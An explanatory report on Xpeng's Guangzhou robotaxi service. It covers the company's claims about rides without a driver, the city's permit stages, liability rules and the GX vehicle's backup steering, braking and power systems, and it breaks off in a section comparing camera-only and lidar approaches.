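# Xpeng's robotaxi rides without a driver in the front seat

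## What Xpeng announced and what "no driver" means

On 25 November 2026, the Chinese carmaker Xpeng announced that its robotaxi had begun carrying passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. A robotaxi is a self-driving taxi that riders order through an app. Xpeng's runs in Guangzhou, the southern Chinese city where the company has its headquarters.

Xpeng's main business is electric cars. It also designs its own chips and driving software, and it is developing humanoid robots and flying cars. Its chairman and chief executive is He Xiaopeng, whose family name is He. The robotaxi service got its present name, XPENG YOYO, in October, according to *XPENG names robotaxi service XPENG YOYO, moves toward public trials* (Wu, 2026). Xpeng is using Guangzhou to test a product it wants to sell. The business news report *何小鹏：小鹏首款Robotaxi定制车型YOYO-01将于2027年发布* (每经网, 2026) says the company will supply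 cars and technology to partners around the world, who will run the fleets themselves.

### What Xpeng and its chief executive said

Xpeng published the news in the morning, and the technology site IT Home (IT之家) had it online at 9:13. *小鹏Robotaxi开启主驾无人载客体验，已获批L4级示范运营资质* (IT之家, 2026) gives the company's phrase, 主驾无人载客体验. Word by word, that is "driver's seat" (主驾), "nobody" (无人), "carrying passengers" (载客) and "experience" (体验). Chinese companies use 体验 for any chance to try a product, including a test drive.

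That afternoon Xpeng held its Tech Day, a yearly show of new technology, in Guangzhou. According to smoothY蓝波 (2026), in *何小鹏回应Robotaxi主驾无人载客*, a motoring blogger's post from the same afternoon, He Xiaopeng instead said on stage that Xpeng had recently started *tests* with nobody in the driver's seat, and that it planned to begin demonstration operation without a driver at the end of the year. Demonstration operation is the stage of Guangzhou's permit system at which a company may try out a passenger service with the public, and Xpeng had received that permit in October. 杨 (2026), in *小鹏发布首款Robotaxi定制车型YOYO-01，计划2027年推出*, reported that the year-end operation would cover only some areas.

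He Xiaopeng spoke about the service again on 5 December, at a party in Guangzhou for the company's twelfth anniversary. He said the robotaxi would formally open to the public that month. IT Home (IT之家) reported this a day later in *小鹏悠游Robotaxi本月正式对公众开放* (2026), the most recent account of where the service stands.

| Date | Speaker | Words | What they describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 November, morning | Xpeng | 载客体验, "passenger experience" | Rides with nobody in the driver's seat, already under way |
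| 25 November, afternoon | He Xiaopeng | 测试, "test" | The same rides, begun "recently" |
| 25 November, afternoon | He Xiaopeng | 示范运营, "demonstration operation" | A service without a driver, planned for the end of 2026 |
| 5 December | He Xiaopeng | 对公众开放, "open to the public" | XPENG YOYO, from December 2026, with no word on the driver's seat |

"Test" is more informative than "experience" because it means that the company still has something to find out and that passengers are taking part in that work. IT Home's December report also calls the current rides a passenger test and still lists demonstration operation with an empty driver's seat as a plan. So on 6 December, Xpeng was testing with passengers and had not yet said that the service itself was running without a driver.

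Xpeng had held permission since August to test on certain Guangzhou roads with no safety officer in the driver's seat, according to 新浪汽车's *小鹏Robotaxi正式公布品牌名“小鹏悠游” 下单小程序同步上线* (2026). It added passengers in November.

The December statement is harder to interpret. He Xiaopeng may have meant that the planned operation with an empty driver's seat would start on time and carry members of the public. This is plausible, since both the empty-seat operation and the public opening were due in December. But Xpeng could also open the service to everyone in cars that still have an employee at the wheel, and keep testing cars with an empty driver's seat separately. IT Home reports the two plans side by side without connecting them. *何小鹏宣布小鹏Robotaxi命名悠游本月向公众开放*, a post by the car reviewer 车评人小杜 (2026), paraphrases He as promising families driverless rides across a considerable part of Guangzhou, but "in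 future", which could be well after December.

### Level 2 and Level 4

Xpeng describes its robotaxi as a Level 4 vehicle. SAE International, an engineers' association, defines the levels of driving automation, which run from 0 to 5. China's national standard has the same six levels, as the Internet Info Agency (2026) noted when Xpeng received its first road-test permit. The levels describe how a car and a person divide the work of driving, not how well the car does its part.

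At Level 2, the software steers, brakes and accelerates, but the human is still the driver and has to watch the road the whole time to catch the software's mistakes. At Level 3, the human may look away but must take over when the car signals. At Level 4, nobody has to be ready to take over, provided the car stays within set conditions. Future Transport News' *XPENG rolls out first mass produced robotaxi in Guangzhou* describes this as operation "without human intervention in defined conditions". The conditions might be a particular district, a top speed or the absence of heavy rain. When the car reaches the limit of these conditions, or when a part fails, it has to bring itself to a safe stop. Level 5 would be the same without the set conditions.

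The difference matters for Xpeng because its robotaxi grew out of cars it sells to private buyers with Level 2 assistance. *Robotaxi 即将开启无人运营、机器人脱稿演讲，小鹏科技日迎来了自己的「奇点时刻」* (Chen, 2026) presents this as the company's great advantage. Older robotaxi companies fitted cars with many expensive sensors, Chen writes, whereas Xpeng took an ordinary production car and the technology underlying its Level 2 system and reached demonstration operation in eleven months. That may well make the car cheaper, but it also means that the system's experience with private buyers comes from cars in which somebody was supposed to be watching. The robotaxi has to avoid or handle by itself the mistakes that an attentive owner would have corrected.

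A Level 4 car can still have a person at the wheel. The level describes what engineers designed the system to do, and companies usually keep an employee in the driver's seat until they trust the design. Xpeng did this in its earlier tests, but 快科技's *小鹏Robotaxi再放大招！终端市场定制车型YOYO01官宣：2027年发布* (2026), which covers the November event, reports that the company no longer puts a safety officer in the driver's seat. A passenger therefore can't tell from the term "Level 4" or a Level 4 permit who will be in the car.

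### Safety officers, empty seats and empty cars

A safety officer is an employee who watches the car and can intervene. The officer may be behind the wheel, in another seat or at a remote desk, and how much they can help depends on where they sit.

For example, a robotaxi comes to roadworks where a workman is waving traffic into the oncoming lane. The software misreads the signal and pulls out too early.

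- A safety officer in the driver's seat can brake or steer at once.
- A safety officer in the front passenger seat sees the same danger from almost the same place but has no pedals. This officer depends on whatever the company has fitted, such as a stop button.
- A safety officer at a remote desk sees the road through the car's cameras and over a mobile network. The picture arrives late, if only slightly, and so does any command.
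- If no one is watching, the car has to notice its own mistake.

An empty driver's seat means only that nobody sits behind the wheel. An employee may still be in the front passenger seat or in the back. A fully driverless car has no employee in it, though someone may be watching remotely. The two can look much alike to a passenger, but the difference matters to the company because an employee in the passenger seat costs about as much as one behind the wheel and can still stop some accidents.

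Everyday usage blurs these distinctions. The headlines of two government articles from 2025, for example, don't show how the services they describe differ. In August 2025 Shanghai opened a "driverless" robotaxi service between its Disney resort and Pudong airport. The Shanghai government's *Driverless robotaxi now connects Disney Resort and Pudong airport* (2025) explains below its headline that a safety operator is in the driver's seat because part of the route runs on highways. Half a year earlier, the robotaxi company WeRide had started a service in Beijing with official approval as "fully driverless", according to the Beijing government's *Beijing Expands Its Unmanned Driving Fleet! Up to Five Passengers Per Ride* (2025).

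Reports on Xpeng loosen the wording in the same way. The company's careful phrase refers only to the driver's seat. Chen's headline shortens this to 无人运营, "operation with nobody", and the car reviewer's post refers simply to driverless cars. When Xpeng put its booking app online on 8 October, one headline announced the arrival of a taxi without a driver, weeks before the company first carried passengers with the driver's seat empty.

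### Five questions for any "no driver" claim

Robotaxi services develop in several ways at once. Roland Berger's white paper *Robotaxi商业化白皮书* lists some of them, including the moves from road tests to trial service in set areas, from free rides to regular paid ones, and from a safety officer in the car to none under limited conditions. A company can be advanced in one of these and just starting another, so it helps to ask five separate questions about any announcement: who is in the car, who can stop it, who may ride, where they may ride, and whether they pay. Only some of the answers are public for Xpeng.

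The cars carry passengers with nobody behind the wheel. Neither Xpeng nor any named rider has confirmed whether an employee sits in the front passenger seat.

Xpeng's stated targets suggest that an employee may still be aboard. In a May 2026 press release, the company said it aimed to operate "without on-site safety officer by early 2027". In August, He Xiaopeng gave a looser target of sometime in 2027 for carrying passengers with no safety officer, according to 第一财经's *何小鹏：目标在明年实现Robotaxi无安全员载客运营；组建BD团队加速物理AI商业化* (2026). IT Home repeated that target in its report on the November rides. If Xpeng were already carrying passengers with no employee in the car, it would probably have said so at Tech Day, because that is a much bigger claim than an empty driver's seat.

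This is not a strong inference, because the 2027 target is for regular operation and a few test cars could be ahead of it. A photograph of an empty driver's seat would not settle the matter, but a clear statement from Xpeng about the other seats would. So would the conditions of its permit or a named rider's description of the whole cabin.

**Who can stop it?** The car can stop itself, if it works as a Level 4 system should. Xpeng has also prepared for remote takeover, in which a person at a distant desk helps or controls the car. In August He said that the company had finished developing its platform for this. That month's permit, which let Xpeng test with an empty driver's seat, is called "remote testing", so a remote operator is probably part of the arrangement. But finishing the platform doesn't prove that it works. He didn't say how quickly an operator could stop a car, or whether the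 operator can drive it or only advise it. Xpeng's announcements of the rides also don't explain what a worried passenger can do.

Xpeng has widened access to the rides in steps. Employees began ordering test rides in July, with He Xiaopeng placing the first order. By early October the company had completed more than 2,200 of these internal orders, according to 快科技's *没有司机的出租车登场！小鹏Robotaxi定名“悠游”打车小程序已上线* (2026). Xpeng then launched its booking app and began admitting outsiders who had an invitation code. It said it would keep requiring codes under the October permit during the first phase of demonstration operation, according to 凤凰网科技's *小鹏Robotaxi获广州L4示范运营资格 初期凭邀请码开放体验* (2026).

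These rules apply to the whole service, but it is less clear which riders get a car with an empty driver's seat. Xpeng did not say in November whether the first passengers on such rides were employees, invited guests or people with ordinary codes. On 5 December its robotaxis drove long-serving staff and their families to the anniversary party, but IT Home did not report who, if anyone, was at the wheel. "Open to the public" should mean that anyone can order a ride without a code. If riders still need codes after December, the service will still be a trial by invitation, though a larger one.

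Xpeng's robotaxis operate in Guangzhou, but the areas covered by the permit, the app and the rides with an empty driver's seat are easy to confuse. Monika (2026), in *XPENG receives approval for citywide L4 Robotaxi demonstration operations in Guangzhou*, reported that the permit covers the whole city. In early October, customers could order a car through the app only within a smaller, designated zone. The area for rides with an empty driver's seat may be smaller still, since Xpeng has promised demonstration operation of that kind only in "some areas". It has not named those areas or the streets on which the November tests run.

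The choice of streets affects how much the tests prove. A route of wide, quiet roads that the company has driven hundreds of times is a much easier test than the old centre of Guangzhou at six in the evening. Readers could therefore judge the state of the system better from a map with operating hours than from the word "citywide".

Riders in the internal tests paid 1 yuan per order, about 14 US cents. 新浪汽车 says the charge was meant to check the payment process and the steps of the service. It shows that the app can take payment, but not what people would pay for a ride or what a ride costs Xpeng. The company did not announce a fare for the November rides, and He's promise to open the service in December did not include one.

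## Getting permission to test and carry passengers in Guangzhou

Guangzhou issues permits for self-driving cars in stages. In 2026, Xpeng obtained permits there for road testing in January, remote testing in August and demonstration operation in October. The November rides probably needed both of the last two, because the August permit let Xpeng run cars with no one in the driver's seat and the October permit let it try out a service with the public.

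### Who writes the rules

The national government sets the general rules, and the province and city add the details. In 2021, the ministries for industry, police and transport issued trial rules for testing and demonstrating "intelligent connected vehicles", the official Chinese term. Guangdong, the province around Guangzhou, issued its own measures in 2022. The government of Shantou, another city in Guangdong, bases its draft rules on both the national rules and the provincial measures (*汕头市智能网联汽车道路测试与示范应用管理实施细则（试行）（征求意见稿）*).

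Guangzhou's transport, industry and police bureaus had already issued joint guidance on road tests in 2020, published in the city's official gazette (广州市人民政府, 2020). Districts have also written their own rules. Huangpu issued guidelines in 2022 for demonstration operation of self-driving taxis, ride-hailing cars and buses, according to China Services Info's *Huangpu to add 30 new test roads for intelligent connected vehicles* (2023).

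The city then passed a full regulation, which took effect on 28 February 2025. It commits Guangzhou to building pilot areas where self-driving and human-driven cars share the road (Qiu, 2025, *Pony.ai launches robotaxi routes in Guangzhou*). The draft also supported self-driving vehicles at airports and ports, on highways and in taxi and bus services (Zheng, 2024, *Guangzhou drafts rules for self-driving*).

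Reports on Xpeng's permits do not name the office that granted them. The same three bureaus probably granted them jointly, since they issued the 2020 guidance and a joint body also makes these decisions in Shantou.

Shantou's conditions give a fair idea of what an applicant has to show. Under 汕头市人民政府's *道路测试与示范应用主体、驾驶人及车辆相关要求*, a company that wants to test on public roads must:

- be a legal entity registered in China that makes, develops or tests vehicles or their technology
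- have enough money to compensate people for injury and damage
- have a procedure for evaluating the automated driving functions
- be able to watch its cars remotely in real time, and to record, analyse and reconstruct events
- protect the cars and the monitoring platform against cyberattacks.

A company that wants to carry people or goods also needs a plan for the demonstration. Several companies may apply together if at least one of them can run the service and they have agreed who pays for any harm. That option would suit Xpeng's plan to supply the cars and leave the fleets to partners.

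Guangzhou works under the same national and provincial rules, but its own conditions may be stricter.

### Road testing with a safety officer at the wheel

A road-test permit lets a company test automated driving on stretches of public road that the city has designated. It does not allow a taxi service for the public, and the safety officer stays in the driver's seat at this stage.

Xpeng's car first had to pass a third-party test on a closed site, according to *XPeng Chairman* (Zhang and Xing, 2026). Xpeng announced the result and the permit on 2 March, although 快科技 dates the permit itself to January.

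He Xiaopeng said at the time that the test car had already completed a taxi trip, from setting off to billing, with nobody in the driver's seat. Xpeng did not have permission to do this on public roads until August, so he was probably describing tests on a closed site. Zhang and Xing don't say where the tests took place.

This was the second time Xpeng had started road testing in Guangzhou. In October 2022 it had received a road-test permit for the G9, an electric car it was already selling, and in April 2023 it received a permit to test with passengers. Zhang and Xing report that Xpeng then changed its approach to automated driving so much that the new robotaxi had to start from scratch.

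The restart makes sense as a safety measure. Road test results apply to a particular car running particular software. If a company replaces both, the old results are little help in predicting how the new car will behave at a junction, even if the same engineers built it. Xpeng still had its staff's experience of running tests and applying for permits, which may have helped it move faster the second time.

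### Remote testing with an empty driver's seat

Xpeng announced the second permit on 27 August. The safety officer no longer has to sit behind the wheel and instead watches the car, and can take it over, through a cloud platform, according to 实时速报's *已实现L2至L4能力贯通！小鹏官宣进入主驾无人关键道路验证* (2026). Xpeng therefore has to show that it can supervise a car remotely, and the permission includes the rules for remote safety officers.

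The permit covers test roads of classes one, two and three. Neither 实时速报 nor 第一财经 says how the classes differ or which streets are in each.

The two outlets also describe the permission differently. 实时速报 writes that Xpeng may test without a safety officer in the driver's seat. 第一财经 uses 全无人, "fully driverless", which would mean that no employee has to be in the car. The narrower description is safer to rely on because it matches the wording Xpeng used in November. But the permit may allow more than Xpeng has chosen to do so far, since a company with permission to run empty cars can still put an employee in the passenger seat while it gains experience.

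实时速报 also wrongly presents the August permit as the move from closed testing to real traffic. Xpeng was already testing on open roads by early March. The August permit instead changed where the safety officer sat.

The permit was still for testing. It did not give Xpeng the right to offer the public a taxi service.

### Demonstration operation across the city

Xpeng announced the third permit on 26 October. Its official name is 广州市智能网联汽车应用示范运营资格 (qualification for demonstration operation of intelligent connected vehicles in Guangzhou). The permit allows Xpeng to carry passengers in Level 4 cars anywhere in the city.

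This stage tests the service as well as the car. Xpeng wants to improve how it responds to orders, sends out cars, picks people up and handles problems, according to 凤凰网科技. It will also measure how much of the day each car is in use and what the service costs. Monika adds that Xpeng will adjust pick-up points and coordinate trips between districts.

Demonstration operation is still a trial. Shanghai's rules, for example, set separate requirements for a commercial service, including vehicle approval and registration, and permission to run a transport service. Xpeng's announcement of the Guangzhou permit did not include fares or the number of cars.

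It is also unclear whether the October permit covers an empty driver's seat. When Xpeng announced the permit, it said it planned to carry passengers without safety drivers the following year, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG YOYO Secures L4 Autonomous Driving Demo Permit* (2026). A month later it was carrying passengers with the driver's seat empty and calling this a test. The permit's text would show whether Xpeng is combining the two permissions or needs a further approval before it can run the planned year-end service with the seat empty.

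### How far "citywide" reaches

A citywide permit sets the largest area a company may serve, and the company decides how much of it to use. Xpeng has said it will expand gradually.

When the app opened, it accepted orders only within a designated zone, and Xpeng has not published a map of any larger zone. Rides with an empty driver's seat may be limited to even fewer streets. If they still depend on the August permit, they can use only roads that Guangzhou has opened for testing and that belong to the three classes.

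Xpeng could describe its October permit as citywide even if it doesn't offer rides without a driver throughout the city. For example, the permit covers a trip from a suburb to a hospital in the old centre. But the app may reject the order because the suburb is outside the service area, or Xpeng may send a car with a safety officer at the wheel because part of the route is unsuitable for a car without one.

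### Eight months and eleven months

On the morning of the November announcement, Xpeng said it had taken eight months to begin road tests without a safety officer in the driver's seat and eleven months to obtain the demonstration permit. IT Home reported both figures without a starting date.

Both appear in the same sentence, so Xpeng probably counted them from the same date. The table shows the number of months from each date Xpeng might have used.

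| Starting point | Months to the August permit | Months to the October permit |
|---|---|---|
| G9 road-test permit, October 2022 | 46 | 48 |
| Road-test permit, January 2026 | 7 | 9 |
| Robotaxi business unit, March 2026 | 5 | 7 |

The eight-month claim roughly fits these dates, since January to August is seven months, or eight if both January and August count. The eleven-month claim doesn't fit any of them. Eleven months before the October announcement was late November 2025, before the road-test permit and well before Xpeng set up its robotaxi unit. Xpeng may be counting from an internal decision to start the project. A start around the beginning of December 2025 would nearly match both figures.

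Xpeng could have made its progress sound faster by counting from March, so it has not exaggerated its speed by choosing a late start date. The larger omission is the G9, because the short figures cover only the new car and its software. Xpeng first received permission to test a self-driving car in Guangzhou four years before the October permit.

Even if the figures are right, they measure how quickly Xpeng obtained permission, which depends partly on the car and partly on the city. Xpeng is based in Guangzhou and develops and builds the robotaxi there, so the city has an economic interest in the project. An undated draft plan, 广州市工业和信息化局's *关于促进汽车产业加快发展的意见（征求意见稿）*, sets a target of 10,000 self-driving vehicles in commercial operation by 2027, with the whole city open to them. The city's interest is a reason to ask for the test results as well as the dates, though it doesn't show that officials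 lowered their standards for Xpeng.

### Distance, fares, insurance and incidents

When Xpeng announced its permits, it gave the number of rides its employees had taken. The reports do not include how far its cars drove to qualify, how often a safety officer intervened, whether there were any crashes, or the amount of insurance.

Other places publish the conditions they set. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* collects many of them, along with the national rules. It is an unofficial guide, and its compiler used language models to prepare it, so the details need checking against the official texts. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026):

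- Jiangmen, also in Guangdong, requires a company to have a minimum amount of testing and demonstration experience before it may charge passengers. The company must also carry insurance and publish its prices.
- Pingshan, a district of Shenzhen, raises the required experience from one stage to the next. It adds safeguards for motorways and expressways, and companies must report crashes.
- Shanghai requires a company to suspend operation immediately and report to the authorities after certain serious crashes.

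Guangzhou may well have similar conditions, but these examples don't show what its thresholds are. If Xpeng published the terms of its permits, readers could see whether 2,000 employee rides were a large part of what the city required or a small addition to it.

Suspension rules matter especially for a service about to open to the public. A company can keep operating only while it meets the conditions of its permit, and a single serious crash can stop a fleet that had been working normally.

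### Who answers for a violation or a crash

China's national legislature is considering a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, which dates from 2004. The revision had its first reading in August 2026 and includes a separate chapter on self-driving vehicles. If a car breaks a traffic rule while its automated driving function is active, the manufacturer or importer would have to answer for the violation, according to RTHK's *Automated driving comes into view in law update* (2026).

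The draft would also require a manufacturer that believes the violation had nothing to do with the automated driving function to prove it. Police could obtain the car's data after a crash, and self-driving vehicles would need compulsory liability insurance. Authorities could order a manufacturer to suspend a system that poses a safety risk.

This would make Xpeng responsible, as the manufacturer, if one of its robotaxis ran a red light, even if a partner owned the car and ran the service.

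On 7 September the Supreme People's Court issued guidance on compensation for crashes, which courts can use while the new law is a draft. Courts use the Civil Code and the existing traffic law to decide who pays. If a defect in the car caused the crash, the injured person can claim against the producer or the seller. If the cause is unclear, a court can require the manufacturer or operator to hand over complete driving data.

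For example, if a robotaxi with an empty driver's seat hit a cyclist because its software failed to recognise them, the victim could bring a product-liability claim against Xpeng. If the operator had neglected the brakes, it might be responsible instead. Responsibility for a remote safety officer's mistake would be harder to assign, particularly if one company employed the officer and another designed the screen they used. The driving data would be important evidence in each case, and Xpeng or its partner would hold it.

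The court's guidance also provides remedies when a company misrepresents how automated a car is. A company could therefore face legal trouble if it sold a car or a ride as "driverless" when it was not.

A mandatory national safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems takes effect on 1 July 2027. It requires a system to be at least as safe as a qualified and attentive driver, and inspectors will review the company's safety file and run tests. Under the draft traffic law, manufacturers applying to produce a self-driving model would also have to pass a test of whether the car follows traffic rules. Xpeng plans to launch its purpose-designed robotaxi in 2027, so that car may have to meet requirements that did not apply when Guangzhou approved the current one.

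Chinese local regulations must conform to national law, so Guangzhou would have to change its rules if they conflicted with the final version of the traffic law.

### What rivals may do in the same city

Xpeng's permit covers more of Guangzhou than those of most other firms, which allow only testing in parts of the city (郑, 2026, *小鹏获批广州全域L4级Robotaxi示范运营资质*). But several rivals had reached later stages before Xpeng.

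Pony.ai, a robotaxi company with a large business in Guangzhou, launched demonstration routes in February 2025 that linked the city centre with Baiyun Airport and Guangzhou South Railway Station. That was 20 months before Xpeng received its demonstration permit. By March 2026 Pony.ai said its revenue per car in the city, which depended on paying passengers, covered depreciation and operating costs, according to 罗 in *科技广州新观察:广州“智驾领军”构筑全球产业高地*.

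In May 2025, Guangzhou had eight autonomous driving routes running around the clock between central landmarks and transport hubs, according to Guangzhou Daily's *Guangzhou Rolls Out 24/7 Autonomous Driving Network in City Center* (2025). These fixed routes covered far less ground than a citywide permit would, but they served some of the busiest parts of the city.

Pony.ai and WeRide also work in Nansha, a district in the south of the city. GMT8 Press' *Guangdong* (2026) describes the district as Guangzhou's first pilot area for commercial operation without drivers.

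DiDi, China's largest ride-hailing company, began testing fully driverless cars with passengers at all hours in Guangzhou in the last quarter of 2025, according to 环球网. Xpeng did not even carry passengers with the driver's seat empty until about a year later.

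## The car: cameras, computers and backup systems

The robotaxi in Guangzhou is a version of the GX, a six-seat SUV that Xpeng also sells to private buyers. Xpeng announced on 18 May 2026 that the first robotaxi had left its production line, and it launched the private car two days later. The GX is 5.27 metres long and two metres wide. A person can still drive Xpeng's robotaxi, unlike the Cybercab from the American carmaker Tesla, which has no steering wheel.

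### The robotaxi and the private GX

Xpeng calls its approach "pure vision". Cameras film the road, and a neural network turns their images into steering and braking commands. The car has no lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and no high-definition map, which records lanes and kerbs in advance.

Xpeng's press release does not give the number of cameras, their positions or whether the car also has radar. Gasgoo's *Full-Size SUV for the L4 Era Arrives* mentions "multi-sensor fusion" in the private GX, so the robotaxi may have sensors other than cameras. The EVA Cab, a robotaxi planned by the Chinese carmaker Geely, has 43 sensors including lidar, according to Electrek's *XPeng (XPEV) rolls first mass-produced robotaxi off the line, a China first*. Without more detail from Xpeng, outsiders can't tell whether a second camera covers the same stretch of road when mud blocks the first.

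Four of Xpeng's own Turing chips do the computing. Xpeng gives their combined power as 3,000 TOPS, or trillions of operations per second, and Global China EV lists each chip at 750. An operation is a simple calculation, such as multiplying two numbers, and a neural network needs a huge number of them to process each image. Xpeng says the system responds in under 80 milliseconds.

TOPS measure how fast a chip can calculate, which is only loosely related to how well the car drives. DIGITIMES, for instance, equates one Turing chip with three Orin-X chips from the American chipmaker Nvidia. By Global China EV's figures, an Orin-X is rated at about 254 TOPS, so three total about 762. The comparison therefore seems to be based only on rated speed.

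Some of the computing power may also go to jobs other than driving. In the G7, an earlier Xpeng model, two Turing chips ran the driving software and a third ran the cabin's screens and controls, according to KrASIA's *Is Xpeng's G7 the new benchmark for assisted driving*. TechNode reported in November 2025 that Xpeng planned to give the robotaxi two hardware systems that back each other up. If Xpeng split the four chips evenly between them, each system would have 1,500 TOPS, and the driving software would have to run on either one alone.

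Sources disagree about how the private GX differs from the robotaxi. Electrek writes that both cars have the same four chips and the same backups. But He Xiaopeng told reporters in April that Xpeng was reserving backup computing for the robotaxi, according to Gasgoo's *Two High-End Pushes in Four Years*. A blog post by 元气补给占 (2026), *小鹏Robotaxi基于量产旗舰GX打造走纯视觉路线*, says the robotaxi has one more Turing chip than the private car. The post is a weak source, but it fits He's remark. Xpeng has planned a "Robo" version of its cars, with the robotaxi's chips and backups, for private owners, according to ArenaEV's *XPeng plans to unleash three different Robotaxi models next year*. That may explain why some reports say the private car has all four chips.

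Electrek lists privacy glass, reclining "gravity" seats, rear screens and voice control as features of the robotaxi, but Xpeng advertises the same kinds of equipment in the private GX. One planned difference is an outward-facing display on the sun visor, which Xpeng showed in November 2025. It is for communicating with pedestrians, who have no driver to make eye contact with.

### Why an empty driver's seat needs backups

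In an ordinary car, the driver is the backup. If the assistance software freezes, the driver steers, and if the brakes lose their power assistance, the driver can press harder on the pedal. With nobody in the driver's seat, the car needs a second system for each job the driver would have taken over. A remote safety officer can't make up for a broken part, because a remote command to steer still needs a working steering motor.

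The GX needs backup steering even with a driver aboard because electric signals, rather than a metal shaft, connect its steering wheel to the front wheels. The German supplier Bosch developed this steer-by-wire system with Xpeng. According to an Electrek (2026) article on the private GX, it lets software steer faster and more precisely. But the GX is only the third Chinese model to have steer-by-wire, according to ChinaEVHome's *XPeng to Debut Bosch's New-Gen Steer-by-Wire Tech in GX SUV* (2026), so there is little experience of how the parts age in heavy use, and a taxi will wear them out much sooner than a family car.

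According to CEOInterviews.AI's *Live Stream Replay* (2026), a transcript of the GX launch, He Xiaopeng said that a car part must have a failure probability of 10⁻⁵, or one in 100,000. He said the figure for a civil aircraft is 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. He did not say whether these were chances per hour, per trip or over a vehicle's life, and he did not give a measured figure for the GX.

A backup can close a gap of that size, but only if the two systems fail independently. Suppose that a steering system has a one in 100,000 chance of failing on a trip. The chance that two independent systems both fail is

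10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰.

Now suppose that one failure in a hundred has a cause that disables both, such as water in a shared connector. The chance of losing both is then about

10⁻⁵ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁷,

or a thousand times higher. So a second copy of the same part, in the same place and on the same power supply, adds much less safety than the number of copies suggests.

### The six systems

Engineers from AeroHT, Xpeng's flying-car business, helped design the GX's backups and explained them at the launch. They named six systems:

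- Steering: two steer-by-wire systems turn the front wheels. If both fail, the car can steer with its rear wheels or by braking the wheels on one side.
- Braking: an electronic brake and a hydraulic brake back each other up. If both fail, the electric motors can slow the car by recovering energy, and the electronic parking brake can stop it.
- Communication: two sets of wiring, called CAN buses, carry commands between the computers and the moving parts.
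- Low-voltage power: the main supply for the electronics is under the front passenger seat and the backup is under the driver's seat.
- Drive: there is one motor at the front and one at the rear. Each has two control circuits, which use different types of semiconductor.
- Doors: two power supplies feed the electronic lock, which releases within 40 milliseconds of a crash. Mechanical handles inside and outside also open the door.

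The brakes are the best example of independent backups, because a hydraulic fluid leak would not disable an electric motor. A single event could more easily disable both low-voltage supplies. Xpeng put them under the front seats because that is the strongest part of the body, whereas many cars have theirs at the front, where a collision can destroy it. But the two are in the same row, and deep water could reach both.

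Whether the car has a backup motor depends on the version. Three of the four all-electric versions sold to private buyers have only rear-wheel drive, according to a May price list from Internet Info Agency (2026), so they have no second motor at the front. Xpeng has not said which layout the robotaxi uses. Losing the only motor is less dangerous than losing the brakes, but it could leave the car stranded in a junction.

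Xpeng's list of six backup systems leaves out the computer and the cameras. That is understandable for the private GX, where a driver can take over if either fails, but in a robotaxi with an empty driver's seat, a frozen computer is as serious as a failed brake. Xpeng has said that the robotaxi has backup computing, but not how the backup detects that the main computer has failed, or whether it has its own cameras and power. WeRide's published list of backups for the GXR, a robotaxi that also has steer-by-wire, includes the computing units, chassis and brakes, according to IHS Markit.

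### One steering failure at 50 km/h

Suppose a robotaxi is carrying a family around a gentle bend at 50 km/h when the main steering motor stops responding. Xpeng has described the backups but not the full sequence of events, so the account here of how the car detects the failure follows common engineering practice.

The computer continuously sends the steering motor a target angle, and a sensor measures the actual angle of the wheels. If the motor stops, the two angles no longer match. A pothole can also cause a brief mismatch, so the computer waits until the difference has lasted long enough to indicate a fault. It then shuts off the main system and sends its commands to the second one.

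The robotaxi can complete such a switch within 100 milliseconds, 快科技 reported in October. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 1.4 metres in that time.

On a bend, the sideways error matters more than the distance travelled. If the front wheels straightened at the moment of failure, the car would leave its curve by roughly the square of that distance divided by twice the bend's radius. With a radius of 100 metres, the error after 1.4 metres is about one centimetre, which a passenger would hardly feel. After one second it would be nearly a metre. The GX is two metres wide, so a 3.5-metre lane leaves it 75 centimetres to spare on each side.

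The size of the error therefore depends on whether Xpeng's 100 milliseconds include detection. If they do, the error is tiny. If detection takes another 200 milliseconds, the car travels 4.2 metres and drifts about nine centimetres. That is still manageable on this bend, but it would leave less room for error beside a cyclist.

Once the second system is steering, the car is under control again but has lost a layer of protection, so it should end the trip early. According to Gasgoo, if a driver falls ill on the motorway, the private GX switches on its hazard lights, brakes gently, changes lanes, pulls over and calls for help. A robotaxi could do much the same. Braking at a moderate three metres per second squared, it would need about 32 metres and just under five seconds to stop from 50 km/h, and longer if it first had to find a safe place.

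If the second steering system also fails before the car has stopped, the car has to steer to the roadside using its rear wheels and uneven braking. Gasgoo reports that the GX can still do this after three of its four steering methods have failed. Once the car has stopped, the parking brake can hold it, and passengers can open the doors by hand if the electronic lock fails.

### Checking the stated times

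Xpeng has published several other times for the GX or its robotaxi, but not the test results behind them. The table shows how far a car moving at 50 km/h travels in each of these times.

| Xpeng's figure | Distance at 50 km/h | A test that would check it |
|---|---|---|
| Second motor engages in 1 millisecond | 1.4 centimetres | Cut one motor's power under load and record the force at the wheels |
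| Driving system responds in under 80 milliseconds | 1.1 metres | Film a sudden obstacle and time the car's first command to brake |
| Backup takes over in 100 milliseconds | 1.4 metres | Disconnect each system in turn on a bend, timing from the moment of the fault |
| Steering responds in 120 milliseconds | 1.7 metres | Time the wheels' movement after a command, on dry and wet roads |
| Brakes respond in 150 milliseconds | 2.1 metres | Time the braking force after a command, with cold and hot brakes |

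He Xiaopeng compared the last two with 270 milliseconds for steering and 350 for braking in other cars, which he did not name. Some of the delays add up. If the driving system took 80 milliseconds to respond to a child stepping into the road and the brakes took another 150, the car would travel 3.2 metres before it slowed as commanded.

One successful demonstration would not show that the backup steering is reliable. If testers disabled the main steering 300 times and the backup worked every time, they could be 95 percent confident only that it fails in fewer than about one case in a hundred. Showing aircraft-like reliability takes far more evidence, including tests of individual parts and an analysis of faults that could disable both the main and backup steering.

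Euro NCAP, the European car safety programme, assessed the driver assistance in Xpeng's G9 partly by blocking its sensors, and covered the camera completely after a five-minute drive. Outside testers could do the same to a robotaxi with nobody in the driver's seat and record whether it reaches a safe place. Xpeng has not published which faults, if any, testers created in the closed-site test before its January permit.

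### Cameras alone, or cameras with lidar and maps

Robotaxi companies disagree about which sensors a car needs to detect pedestrians. Xpeng and Tesla don't use lidar. Three of their main rivals combine cameras with lidar and detailed maps: Waymo, the American company with the most mature robotaxi business; Baidu, which runs the Apollo Go service in China; and Pony.ai.

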